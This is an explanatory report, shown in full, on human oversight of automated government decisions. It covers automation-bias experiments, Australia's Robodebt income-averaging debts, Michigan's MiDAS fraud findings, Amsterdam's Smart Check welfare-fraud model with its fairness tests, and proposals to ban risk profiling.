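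The closest evidence on officials comes from Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), whose experiments in the Netherlands tested for automation bias and selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants received a prediction about a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some were told that an algorithm had made the prediction, and others that a human expert had. Those told it came from an algorithm were no more likely to follow it, so the experiment found no automation bias.

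A second experiment varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, with no significant difference between predictions from an algorithm and those from an expert. Withdrawing the algorithm would not end selective adherence if staff treated a colleague's opinion the same way.

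When Alon-Barkat and Busuioc repeated the test with civil servants, they found neither automation bias nor selective adherence. They ran this test soon after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud, partly with the help of a discriminatory algorithm. They suspect the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. If so, the effect might fade, and an agency could not assume its staff would be equally careful ten years later.

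Police officers were also selective, though this need not involve stereotypes. In *‘Just like I thought’*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) found that officers followed a system's recommendations when these matched their own professional judgment. Such officers may reject some bad advice, but they will also reject good advice that contradicts a mistaken hunch, which is when a fair system would help most.

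The joint research on recruiters and bankers found mixed evidence of selective adherence. The discriminatory adviser's preference for men influenced male participants more than female ones, as selective adherence would predict. But its preference for Germans influenced Italian participants more than German ones, the opposite of what would happen if people accepted only advice that favoured their own group.

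### Attempts to improve oversight

The best remedy depends on why people misuse advice. The European Commission's description of the project suggests restricting how people use a system if they discriminate on purpose, and giving them more help if they mean well but trust it too much or too little. The experiment found signs of both conscious and unconscious bias, so neither approach is likely to be enough alone.

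**Warnings and explanations.** Participants in the Joint Research Centre study received a warning about the discriminatory adviser and saw a grade for every fact, yet they followed that adviser as often as the fair one. Everyone with an adviser saw these grades, so the study cannot show whether participants would have done worse without them. Selten and colleagues compared recommendations with and without explanations and found that explanations made no difference to how much police officers trusted the system.

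Overseers who record their own judgment before seeing the advice can compare the two. Green and Chen tested this, and in other versions of their experiment they added explanations or told participants the outcome after each prediction. Some of these changes improved predictions, but under none of them could participants reliably judge how accurate the score was, rely on it more when it performed better, or use it without bias. Requiring overseers to decide first may still be worthwhile for the record it leaves, but it is weak evidence that the final decision is fair.

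Gaudeul and colleagues recommend training overseers but did not test it. They cite a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which only evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society relied less on a biased system. This suggests that awareness helps, but people who already know about stereotypes may differ in other ways from people who learn about them through training.

None of these experiments tested whether lighter caseloads help overseers. The recruiters and bankers chose no better than chance even though they had only 12 pairs to consider and no applicants waiting. More time probably helps little when an overseer has nothing further to investigate. It could help much more when a caseworker can telephone the claimant or check a register.

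An agency can also address overreliance on automated tools before it has any overseers to train. In *Automation Bias and Procedural Fairness*, Zerilli proposes a checklist for officials who buy automated systems, to reduce the risk that staff will defer to a tool when it fails. The checklist draws on earlier research, but it would take a trial to find out whether agencies that use it make better decisions.

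All these experiments used predictions, grades or short recommendations. A language model can also write a full argument for its recommendation and answer questions about it. This might help an overseer find a mistake, or it might make bad advice more persuasive. The Dane County test of Llama 3 did not measure either effect, because the commissioner never saw the model's recommendations.

Gaudeul and colleagues want agencies to monitor the decisions that people and software produce together, and to review overrides for signs of bias. This is more promising than relying on what staff say about themselves, but it requires a lot of data. The control group made 5,520 choices, yet its four-point preference for women was statistically significant only at the 5 percent level, not at 1 percent. A small municipality or a court with few judges could take years to record that many decisions.

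## Robodebt and debts raised without human judgment

In the experiments on oversight, a person always made the final choice, but Australia's Robodebt scheme removed human decision-makers from most cases. From July 2015 to November 2019, the Department of Human Services used tax records to look for people who had earned more than they reported while on benefits, and demanded repayment from those it believed it had overpaid. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, Federal Court judge Murphy (2021) found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, or roughly $4,100 each. It recovered about $751 million from 381,000 of them.

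### How averaging created a debt

Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's figures came from employers and could cover a whole year. To compare the two, the software divided the employer's figure evenly across the fortnights in the period, a method called income averaging.

Suppose a student earns $1,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and claims benefits for the next 13, correctly reporting no earnings. The tax record shows $13,000 for the year, an average of $500 a fortnight.

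| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income per fortnight | $1,000 | $0 |
| Income per fortnight after averaging | $500 | $500 |

The student now appears to have hidden $500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. If the benefit fell by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (a simplified rule for this example), the software would calculate an overpayment of $200 a fortnight, or $2,600 in total. The scheme's 10 percent penalty would raise the demand to $2,860, although the student owes nothing.

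Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount all year. It would also have worked for the student if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job, because the software would then have spread the $13,000 over only the 13 fortnights worked. But employers did not have to report a period more precise than the financial year. Murphy declared the debts invalid where the government had relied on averaged tax data alone, without evidence that the person's income was steady. Some recipients had been overpaid, but averaging could not show who they were or how much they owed.

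### The work staff used to do

For years before Robodebt, the department compared tax records with reported earnings. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, later described how staff handled the mismatches (reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). Each year staff reviewed about 20,000 files, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read the file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required the employer to supply more exact pay details. Officers used averaging only in limited circumstances, often after the recipient had agreed that it matched their real income.

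Under Robodebt, the tax figure became the main evidence, and the department could claim a debt without confirmation from the employer or the recipient. The department sent recipients a letter telling them to explain online the difference between the tax figure and the income they had reported. If they did not reply or could not supply enough detail, the software averaged their income and the department demanded repayment. This shifted the burden of proof from the department to recipients.

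Many people could not answer the demands. The demands went back about five years, but the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some employers had gone out of business. Staff designing the letters deliberately left out the compliance team's telephone number to push people online. The department also wrote to addresses that were years old, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40 percent of people made contact.

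Even replying could lead to a false debt. Some people confirmed that the annual total was correct, unaware that the software would then average it. By 27 January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 percent of those subject to the online system, had debts based on averaging. The debt notices did not explain the calculation, so recipients had little chance of finding the mistake.

From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 letters a week, about the number of files its officers had once reviewed in a year. Some of the expected labour savings never came, because the online system worked so badly that the department had to bring in many temporary staff to answer enquiries.

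### Why the scheme lasted four years

In late 2014, before the scheme began, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned officials that averaging might not be lawful. The proposal Cabinet approved in March 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

After many complaints, the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated in 2017. Officials gave him a false explanation of why the earlier legal warning no longer applied, and he reported that the system's rules accurately reflected the law. Ministers then cited his report against their critics.

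Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviewed individual benefit decisions, identified the fault and, according to Murphy, had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases by the end of May 2017. The department corrected those cases as directed, did not appeal, and continued to average other recipients' income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, which made them easier to ignore. Huq accepts that individual review can help to diagnose a wider problem, but here it did not help other recipients because nobody made the department apply the tribunal's findings to their cases.

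The scheme ended after the Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of a steady income. In November the government stopped raising debts on averaged data alone and consented to a court declaration that one such debt, in the *Amato* case, was invalid.

The Royal Commission referred six people for investigation. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) concludes that two of them engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One intentionally misled officials during work on the Cabinet proposal, and the other intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The investigators did not refer either for prosecution because they did not have enough admissible evidence.

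### Compensation and reform up to 2026

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected through averaging and to cancel the remaining debts. Murphy approved a further settlement of $112 million in 2021. At that time he saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful.

The Royal Commission then published thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had not seen. Claimants used them to allege misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knew an act was unlawful, or was recklessly indifferent to whether it was unlawful and to the harm it could cause. In June 2026 another Federal Court judge replaced the earlier settlement with one worth up to $548.5 million, including up to $475 million for compensation, in addition to the $112 million already paid (Beach, 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt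 settlement)*). Because the parties settled, no court has tried the misfeasance claim.

Someone who repaid a debt based wholly on averaging can take a fixed payment of $1,750, while someone who repaid nothing can take $1,000 after showing that the demand caused a loss. Either can instead ask for an individual assessment, which may pay much more but requires evidence. SBS reported about 125,000 registered claimants. Beach expected the last payments by the end of July 2028, more than eight years after the scheme ended.

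In August 2026, the company that had helped finance the case appealed over its share, which Beach had set at $35 million (Caulfield, 2026, *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*). In September, parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026). According to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*, the legislation exempts the compensation from tax and income tests, so a payment for a false welfare debt will not reduce anyone's current benefit.

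Reform of automation itself has moved more slowly. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the government consider a consistent legal framework for automated services. It says agencies that automate decisions should give people a clear way to seek review, explain the process in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommends that the government consider a body that could audit automated decisions for technical faults, bias and ease of use. These proposals resemble Green's institutional oversight more than a non-automation default, since none requires a person to make the decision.

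The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, some only in principle. But an opinion article in The New Daily (2026) complained in April that neither the framework nor the auditing body existed. The anti-corruption investigators, however, reported that the government had carried out the commission's recommendations on the budget process and on agencies' dealings with the Ombudsman. One of those recommendations would require proposals circulated to Cabinet ministers to include any legal advice on whether they need new legislation. The 2015 proposal had not included such advice. Carney, a former tribunal member whose earlier criticism of averaging helped prompt new legal advice in 2018, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individuals better but do little about the deeper reasons governments build such systems.

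Any future framework will also have to define automation. Parliament of Australia's *Chapter 5* gives a Senate committee's definition, which includes software that recommends a decision to an official or guides the official through the facts. A law that used this definition would cover decision support, so an agency could not avoid the rules by adding someone to approve the result.

### Michigan's MiDAS

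Michigan made a similar mistake with more serious accusations. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its Unemployment Insurance Agency used a computer system called MiDAS to identify fraud and impose penalties. The system made some findings without any staff involvement and referred other cases to an investigator. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results of the state's later review of both kinds:

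| | Computer alone | Computer, then an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud findings reviewed | 40,195 | 22,589 |
| Share the state reversed | 85% | 44% |

MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports a total of 43,928 reversals. A higher error rate of 93 percent circulated widely, for example in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). It came from an earlier, partial review, in which the state found no fraud in 20,965 of 22,427 cases, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims*.

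The gap between 85 and 44 percent suggests investigators helped, but it does not measure how much, because cases were not randomly assigned to them. If the cases that reached an investigator had stronger evidence of fraud from the start, the state would have reversed fewer of them even if the investigators had done nothing. The review also left out 4,955 cases that claimants had already taken through an appeal.

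A claimant whose case was reversed could still owe money. The agency said that in most of the reversed cases, people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. In others, the agency had relied on an employer's wage figure for a whole quarter and later found that the person had earned the money before or after the weeks on benefits.

That second fault is income averaging again. If someone earns $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter and then claims unemployment benefit, averaging assigns $400 to every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), an interim account, covers only cases with some staff involvement. By then the state had reversed 6,872 of the 14,454 cases it had reviewed,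 and averaged wages explained 72 percent of the reversals. Staff involvement had therefore failed to prevent thousands of false findings. Another 15 percent of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information, which suggests that a telephone call at the start would have prevented some of the false findings.

Michigan stopped issuing fraud findings by computer alone in August 2015 and gave the decisions to trained staff. *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) describes a 2017 court agreement that also requires the agency to obtain wage records it can match to particular weeks and to delay collection while an appeal is pending. The weekly records are probably the more important change, because without them staff could keep averaging wages across weeks.

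### Whether a person would have prevented the debts

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the Royal Commission's conclusion that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm" Robodebt did. The scheme's history supports this only if the human element includes the officer's investigation. In 2015, before the online system opened, the department ran a manual version in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax figure when a recipient did not respond. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* counts this manual programme as the first stage of Robodebt. An official who has to apply an unlawful formula produces the same unlawful debt as a computer, though more slowly. A legal limit on fully automated decisions might not have covered this version.

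A fairness audit could also have missed the main fault. Even if averaging had produced false debts at the same rate for men and women, and for every ethnic group, all the debts based on averaging alone would still have been invalid. Comparing people in steady jobs with people in casual ones would have revealed more, but the auditors would have needed real payslips. If they had counted each unanswered letter as a confirmed debt, the system would have looked accurate. Comparisons between groups are more useful for detecting the kind of discrimination found in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

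Anyone who knew Robodebt's rule could have found its fault by testing it on one hypothetical student, without a statistical audit. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) contrasts this rule, which people wrote, with algorithms that learn from data and behave less predictably. A default against automation could have stopped the scheme only if its standard had required legal authority and accurate evidence as well as equal treatment of groups.

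A requirement to justify the system in advance, as Green proposes, would have helped only if the justification had been honest. Robodebt went through Cabinet and then an Ombudsman's investigation, and officials misled both. A reviewer who depends on the agency's description needs the power to obtain the agency's legal advice and test the rule on real files.

Keeping the old investigations would have protected most recipients, though crudely, by limiting how many cases the department could pursue. The original plan covered 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years. At about 20,000 files a year, officers would have needed more than 40 years to review them all. The government would have failed to recover some genuine overpayments, but perhaps not many. The Royal Commission thought the files officers had already reviewed for those years had probably yielded most of the money owed.

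## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Smart Check was Amsterdam's model for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. The city took more care with it than Australia did with Robodebt, where the government demanded payment before anyone had shown that the debts were correct. Amsterdam tested the model for bias, ran a similar test on its own caseworkers and gave journalists the code. It still could not prove the model fair, and had to decide what to do.

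The city was cautious because of earlier Dutch failures. In the childcare benefits scandal, the national government used an algorithm to build risk profiles of parents. Over six years, the government wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and pushed some families into poverty. The cabinet resigned over the scandal in 2021. These figures come from Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newsroom Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw.

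SyRI was a national system that combined records from several agencies to pick out people who might be committing fraud. In February 2020 a court in The Hague ruled that the law behind it violated the right to private life, partly because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom (2025) cites SyRI and the childcare scandal as evidence that algorithms without proper safeguards can lead to bias, discrimination and arbitrary treatment.

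Rotterdam had its own model for ranking welfare recipients. According to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, it considered people's clothing and fluency in Dutch and targeted single mothers with migrant backgrounds. The city's audit office had already warned that Rotterdam's algorithms could produce biased results, and MPs raised this with the government in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Bouchallikh en Bromet* (2021). Rotterdam suspended the model. A later policy from the city government, Gemeente Rotterdam, rules out algorithms that base decisions directly or indirectly on data traceable to a person's origin.

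### How Smart Check worked

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and can send a suspicious application to the investigations department. Investigators may demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home, sometimes unannounced. Payment may be delayed in the meantime. Investigators find no wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations, according to figures from Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city.

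Smart Check, which the city began designing in 2019, was meant to take over the first screening. People it flagged were investigated, not automatically refused. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those cases. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes reducing debt collection as the main aim, since people who receive too much benefit have to pay it back.

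The model used 15 facts about each application, called features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, along with postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model whose scoring people can inspect. In its basic form, such a model learns a separate curve for how each feature raises or lowers the score, then adds up the effects for each applicant. A caseworker could then see, for example, that three recent addresses had raised the score more than low savings had reduced it. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

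The caseworker would still not know whether three addresses should count against anyone. The model learned how to treat such details from about 3,400 past investigations, and Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* identifies several problems with this training data. City staff had decided which cases were "investigation-worthy", a label that the city admitted was open to interpretation. If they had wrongly applied it more often to migrants, the model could learn to do the same. More than half of the training cases had the label, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged only about 7 percent of people, so problems were far more common in the training data than among the applicants the model would screen.

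### One model and four verdicts

Lighthouse Reports obtained the first model's results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The last measure in the table, which Lighthouse Reports calls the false positive share, is the number of people wrongly flagged divided by the total number of people in the group, including those whose applications did contain problems.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
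| False discovery rate | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive rate | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |

The model's flags were more likely to be wrong for Dutch applicants than for non-Dutch applicants, so the false discovery rate points to bias against Dutch applicants. The other measures all point to bias against non-Dutch applicants.

The false positive share is the share flagged multiplied by the false discovery rate. For Dutch applicants, 34.58 percent × 39.60 percent gives about 13.7 percent. The model's flags were correct somewhat more often for non-Dutch applicants, but it flagged so many more of them that a larger share faced a needless investigation.

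The table also gives enough information to calculate the base rates. Wrongly flagged applicants made up 13.70 percent of all Dutch applicants and 25.86 percent of the Dutch applicants with nothing to investigate. About 53 percent of Dutch applicants therefore had nothing to investigate, so their base rate was about 47 percent. The same calculation gives about 60 percent for non-Dutch applicants. With base rates this far apart, an imperfect model could not have equalised every measure, as the COMPAS dispute showed. Both rates are also far above the 7 percent that caseworkers ordinarily flagged, so the table is probably a poor guide to how many ordinary applicants the model would have sent for investigation.

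Amsterdam chose to equalise the false positive share because officials wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigation evenly across groups. They thought the false discovery rate gave too much weight to the model's efficiency. The choice follows from the harm at stake, and the city made its reasons public.

The chosen measure has a weakness, however, because a group with more genuine errors has fewer members whom the model can wrongly flag. If the city had brought the non-Dutch false positive share down to 13.7 percent, with the base rates unchanged, those wrong flags would all have fallen on the 40 percent of non-Dutch applicants without errors. Their false positive rate would have been 34 percent, compared with 26 percent for Dutch applicants. The city would have met its standard exactly, but non-Dutch applicants without errors would still have been more likely than their Dutch counterparts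 to face an investigation.

### Correcting the first model

The city tried the first model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's chosen measure, the model was 30 percent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14 percent more likely to wrongly flag men.

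The city then tested its caseworkers for bias too, which few agencies do. They were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. This gave Amsterdam the comparison that Green's proposal calls for. Lighthouse Reports concludes that the first version of the model was more biased against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers were.

To reduce the bias by nationality, the data scientists reweighted the training data, making some past cases count for more and others for less. A simple version of the technique works as follows, with 100 invented cases for each group:

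| | Western nationality | Non-Western nationality |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation-worthy | 40 cases, each counted as 1.25 | 60 cases, each counted as 0.83 |
| Not investigation-worthy | 60 cases, each counted as 0.83 | 40 cases, each counted as 1.25 |
| Weighted base rate | 50% | 50% |

Reweighting trains the model as if both groups had problems equally often, so the model is less likely to treat facts associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of trouble. This corrects for the original difference if biased investigators caused it, but if the difference was real, reweighting hides it and the model will misjudge both groups. Amsterdam could not tell which was true because it had no independent record of who had made errors.

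In tests, reweighting gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share, as the city wanted, and internal testing suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model was more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other applicants, and that reweighting widened this gap. A city spokesperson said the bias analysis had not considered whether applicants had children. The gap in the false discovery rate between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants also grew.

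Hans de Zwart, a former director of Bits of Freedom who advised the city informally, had warned that reweighting could still leave a bias against migrant women, or against those in certain neighbourhoods.

### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model, and a flag could now lead to an investigation. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. Women were 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but the number rose, and the investigations it prompted were barely more likely to find a problem than those prompted by caseworkers.

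Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to the threshold of 0.56, which was probably too low for ordinary applicants because the training data contained so many problem cases. Raising the threshold would have been easy, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

Part of the gap between men and women could have been chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 100 men and 122 women, or 22 percent more women. If the model were equally likely to wrongly flag either sex, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11 percent of the time. The real numbers may have been different, but a pilot of this size was too small to establish or rule out a moderate bias.

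City staff's judgments may also have affected the result, because in every test their conclusion about a file determined whether the flag counted as wrong. If they cleared Dutch women readily but tended to confirm suspicions about migrants, more of the flags on Dutch women would be recorded as mistakes. This doubt applies equally to the test of the caseworkers, who showed the same pattern as the model in the pilot, so the finding that caseworkers were harder on Dutch nationals is less certain than it sounds.

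Published accounts disagree about what caseworkers did during the pilot. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced their screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The MIT Technology Review story says that a person reviewed each application at the same time as the model. *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, may explain the difference. Under the procedure it describes, an enforcement employee first checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, and staff who handled the unflagged ones could still refer them for investigation. If the pilot followed this procedure, people did review the applications, but only after the model had sorted them, so their judgments could not serve as an independent comparison.

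The city's own summary of the project, on openresearch.amsterdam, is more favourable. It reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive, but it gives no performance figures. Lighthouse Reports based its less favourable account on counts of correct and incorrect flags, so that account is better supported. However, the city had to run the journalists' tests itself because data protection law prevented it from sharing individual records, and it could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

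According to the register entry, a second employee investigated each confirmed flag, a third made the final decision, and staff received instructions and training on automation bias. Smart Check was decision support with several layers of human oversight, so under the narrow reading of a non-automation default, Amsterdam could have adopted it without proving anything about its fairness. Only the broad reading would have required the tests the city chose to run.

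### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, but Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that "this is not discriminating." He and others on the team wanted about another year of testing. The city council accepted the alderman's decision in April 2024. The city estimated that the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

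Amsterdam thus applied something close to a non-automation default, although no law obliged it to.

Some people had opposed the project from the start. The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and other citizens, heard about the plan in late 2021. Its objections led the city to drop age and some other variables from the model. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, which it said affected citizens' fundamental rights. It argued that processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

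Arithmetic supports part of this argument. Among 1,000 applicants, 30 would be committing fraud. A model that caught 24 of them and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the other 970 would produce 97 false alarms, so four out of five flags would be wrong. Smart Check also looked for honest mistakes, which are presumably more common than fraud, so its flags might have been right more often. The council's privacy concern would still remain, because the model examined everyone who applied.

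De Zwart advised the city to stop in early November 2023. He thought the model risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown a need for it. He also rejected using data about past behaviour to judge what people might do. He suggested that if the city wanted an algorithm, it could build one to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. Such a model would also make mistakes, but they would probably lead to unnecessary letters rather than unnecessary home visits.

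Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, found the decision to stop difficult for a different reason. He said that going back to caseworkers was also a decision, and that their process was biased too. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, when nobody had systematically tried to correct the caseworkers' bias.

The critics did not defend the caseworkers. When a reporter asked Anke van der Vliet, a long-standing member of the Participation Council, about discrimination in the existing process, she said the council had always called it discriminatory. She wanted the city to deal with other problems, such as benefits that had not kept up with the cost of living and distrust of claimants.

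Stopping was reasonable given the pilot's results. The model led to more investigations and was little better at finding problems, so it offered applicants no clear benefit to weigh against the risk of discrimination. Berkers and Chen would have a much stronger case if the pilot had confirmed the 20 percent gain in accuracy, because keeping the caseworkers would then have meant more mistakes. Their criticism is most convincing about what happened after the city stopped, because the city had spent years measuring and correcting the model's bias and by then also had evidence of bias among its own staff.

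### The promised report on human bias

Amsterdam promised to write a report on human bias in its welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times. The city does not appear to have published it since.

In a mid-2024 letter to councillors, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, Groot Wassink wrote that the city could not prevent bias entirely because everyone has some. He pointed to existing safeguards, including a rule that a second person checks every decision on an application. He announced a pilot to study the problem, in which the city would continue to check suspicious cases and add checks on randomly chosen ones.

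The random checks are the most useful part of this plan because they would include people whom staff do not suspect. Suppose random checks found serious errors in 10 percent of women's files and 10 percent of men's, while caseworkers had referred twice as many women as men for investigation. A higher error rate among women could not then explain the difference. The city does not appear to have published any results from this pilot either.

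Complaints are a poor substitute for such checks. The letter reports 301 complaints about how staff had treated people between 2021 and 2023, but the city did not sort them by type. Since 2020 it had recorded only four complaints with the word "discrimination" in the subject description. People whom a caseworker wrongly refers for investigation are unlikely to know whether their sex or nationality played a part.

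In 2025 the Nederlandse Arbeidsinspectie, the Dutch labour inspectorate, interviewed 18 caseworkers in nine municipalities and went through fictional applications with them. The caseworkers differed, even within the same municipality, in how much they considered an applicant's circumstances, and the inspectorate concluded that this could lead to unequal treatment. Managers said that their quality checks revealed little about how staff used their discretion. In three municipalities, caseworkers did not routinely speak to applicants, although nearly everyone interviewed thought personal contact was necessary to understand a person's situation.

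The study is too small to show which groups do worse, and it covers decisions on benefits, not the choice of whom to investigate. It still weakens the assumption that a human process automatically gives people individual attention. When MPs asked about the findings, the responsible minister replied in Tweede Kamer's *Antwoord van minister Aartsen* (2026) that municipalities are in charge of their own application procedures and that the law leaves room to consider what a person needs.

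### Whether to ban risk profiling

Some critics think better testing would not have solved the problem. *Automating Suspicion* (June 2026), by the human rights organisation Amnesty International, calls for a ban on risk profiling in social security, law enforcement and migration, whether or not a person makes the final decision. It defines risk profiling as assessing how likely people are to break a law or rule. The proposed ban covers fixed rules as well as machine learning, and would have ruled out Smart Check regardless of its error rates. The ban goes further than a non-automation default because it would apply even to a system proven fair.

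Amnesty International bases its case on earlier investigations in several countries, a legal analysis and a survey of 133 academic publications. It argues that agencies lack reliable data on fraud, so they train models on substitutes, such as overpayments that may have been honest mistakes. It also argues that removing nationality or postcodes from the data does not remove their influence, because past discrimination also affects people's housing, spending and work.

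Another argument is that a model can reinforce uneven checking through feedback. Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, 100 of whom have made errors. If an agency randomly checks 400 people in the first group and 100 in the second, it will find about 40 errors in the first and 10 in the second. A model trained on the number of errors found could rate the first group as four times as risky, leading the agency to check even more people in that group.

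Amnesty International also argues that human review comes too late, because someone selected for investigation by a profile has already been treated as a suspect, even if an official later finds nothing wrong. This is a strong objection to the safeguards described in Smart Check's register entry, since most of them applied after the model had selected someone. The employee who first checked each flag could stop some needless investigations, but only by disagreeing with the model.

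The argument is less persuasive as a reason to prefer caseworkers, who also profile people when they single out an application because it resembles past frauds. A ban would help claimants more if agencies replaced risk scores with random checks, or with checks on specific contradictions in a file, than if they relied on hunches again. Checking everyone would treat people equally but can be very intrusive. Until 2007, Amsterdam's policy was to visit every applicant at home.

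Amnesty International's claim that risk profiling in these fields is inherently discriminatory is also hard to establish from past failures, because many involved poorly designed or untested systems. Amsterdam's failure is stronger evidence because the city took more care, but it is still only one model with an unsuitable threshold. Algorithm Audit, a Dutch organisation that reviews government algorithms, would allow profiling of welfare recipients under strict conditions if the system does not use protected characteristics such as gender. Smart Check did not use gender but still seemed to treat men and women differently, so that condition would not be enough.

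### A live test in the United Kingdom

The UK is now testing a model for a similar purpose. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (November 2026) reported that the Department for Work and Pensions was trying out AI to identify claims for review in Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit for people of working age. The reviews check whether claims are correct. The department says staff will make all decisions, but critics have raised concerns about bias, transparency and stress for claimants.

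A month earlier, the MP Ben Spencer had asked the department how many claims AI had referred for investigation, how many of those referrals had been upheld, and how the rates differed between groups protected by equality law. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use AI or machine learning "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation", and it gave no figures for any group.

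That answer is compatible with the test, because checking whether a claim is correct is not a fraud investigation. The reviewer could still find something suspicious and refer the claim. The distinction may not matter much to a claimant the model has selected, since she has to account for her finances either way. The promise that staff will decide does not address who gets selected, which is where the bias appeared in Amsterdam. To check whether its model selects people fairly, the department would need to review a random sample of claims alongside the ones the model picks, and compare the results by group.

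## Health care rules that reserve decisions for clinicians

Amsterdam could stop using Smart Check because it still had caseworkers to take over. Arkansas found it much harder to return to human judgment after 2016, when it used a formula to set how many hours of home care disabled people would receive. The programme, ARChoices, pays carers to help people get out of bed, wash and eat so that they can stay out of nursing homes. It is part of Medicaid, the health insurance for people on low incomes that US states and the federal government fund together.

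### How Arkansas replaced its nurses' judgment

Before 2016, a nurse visited each person, asked questions and chose the number of hours. *ARChoices*, a briefing by Legal Aid of Arkansas, whose lawyers sued the state, reports that nurses afterward still asked more than 280 questions, but software used only about 60 of the answers to sort each person into one of 23 groups. Everyone in a group received the same hours.

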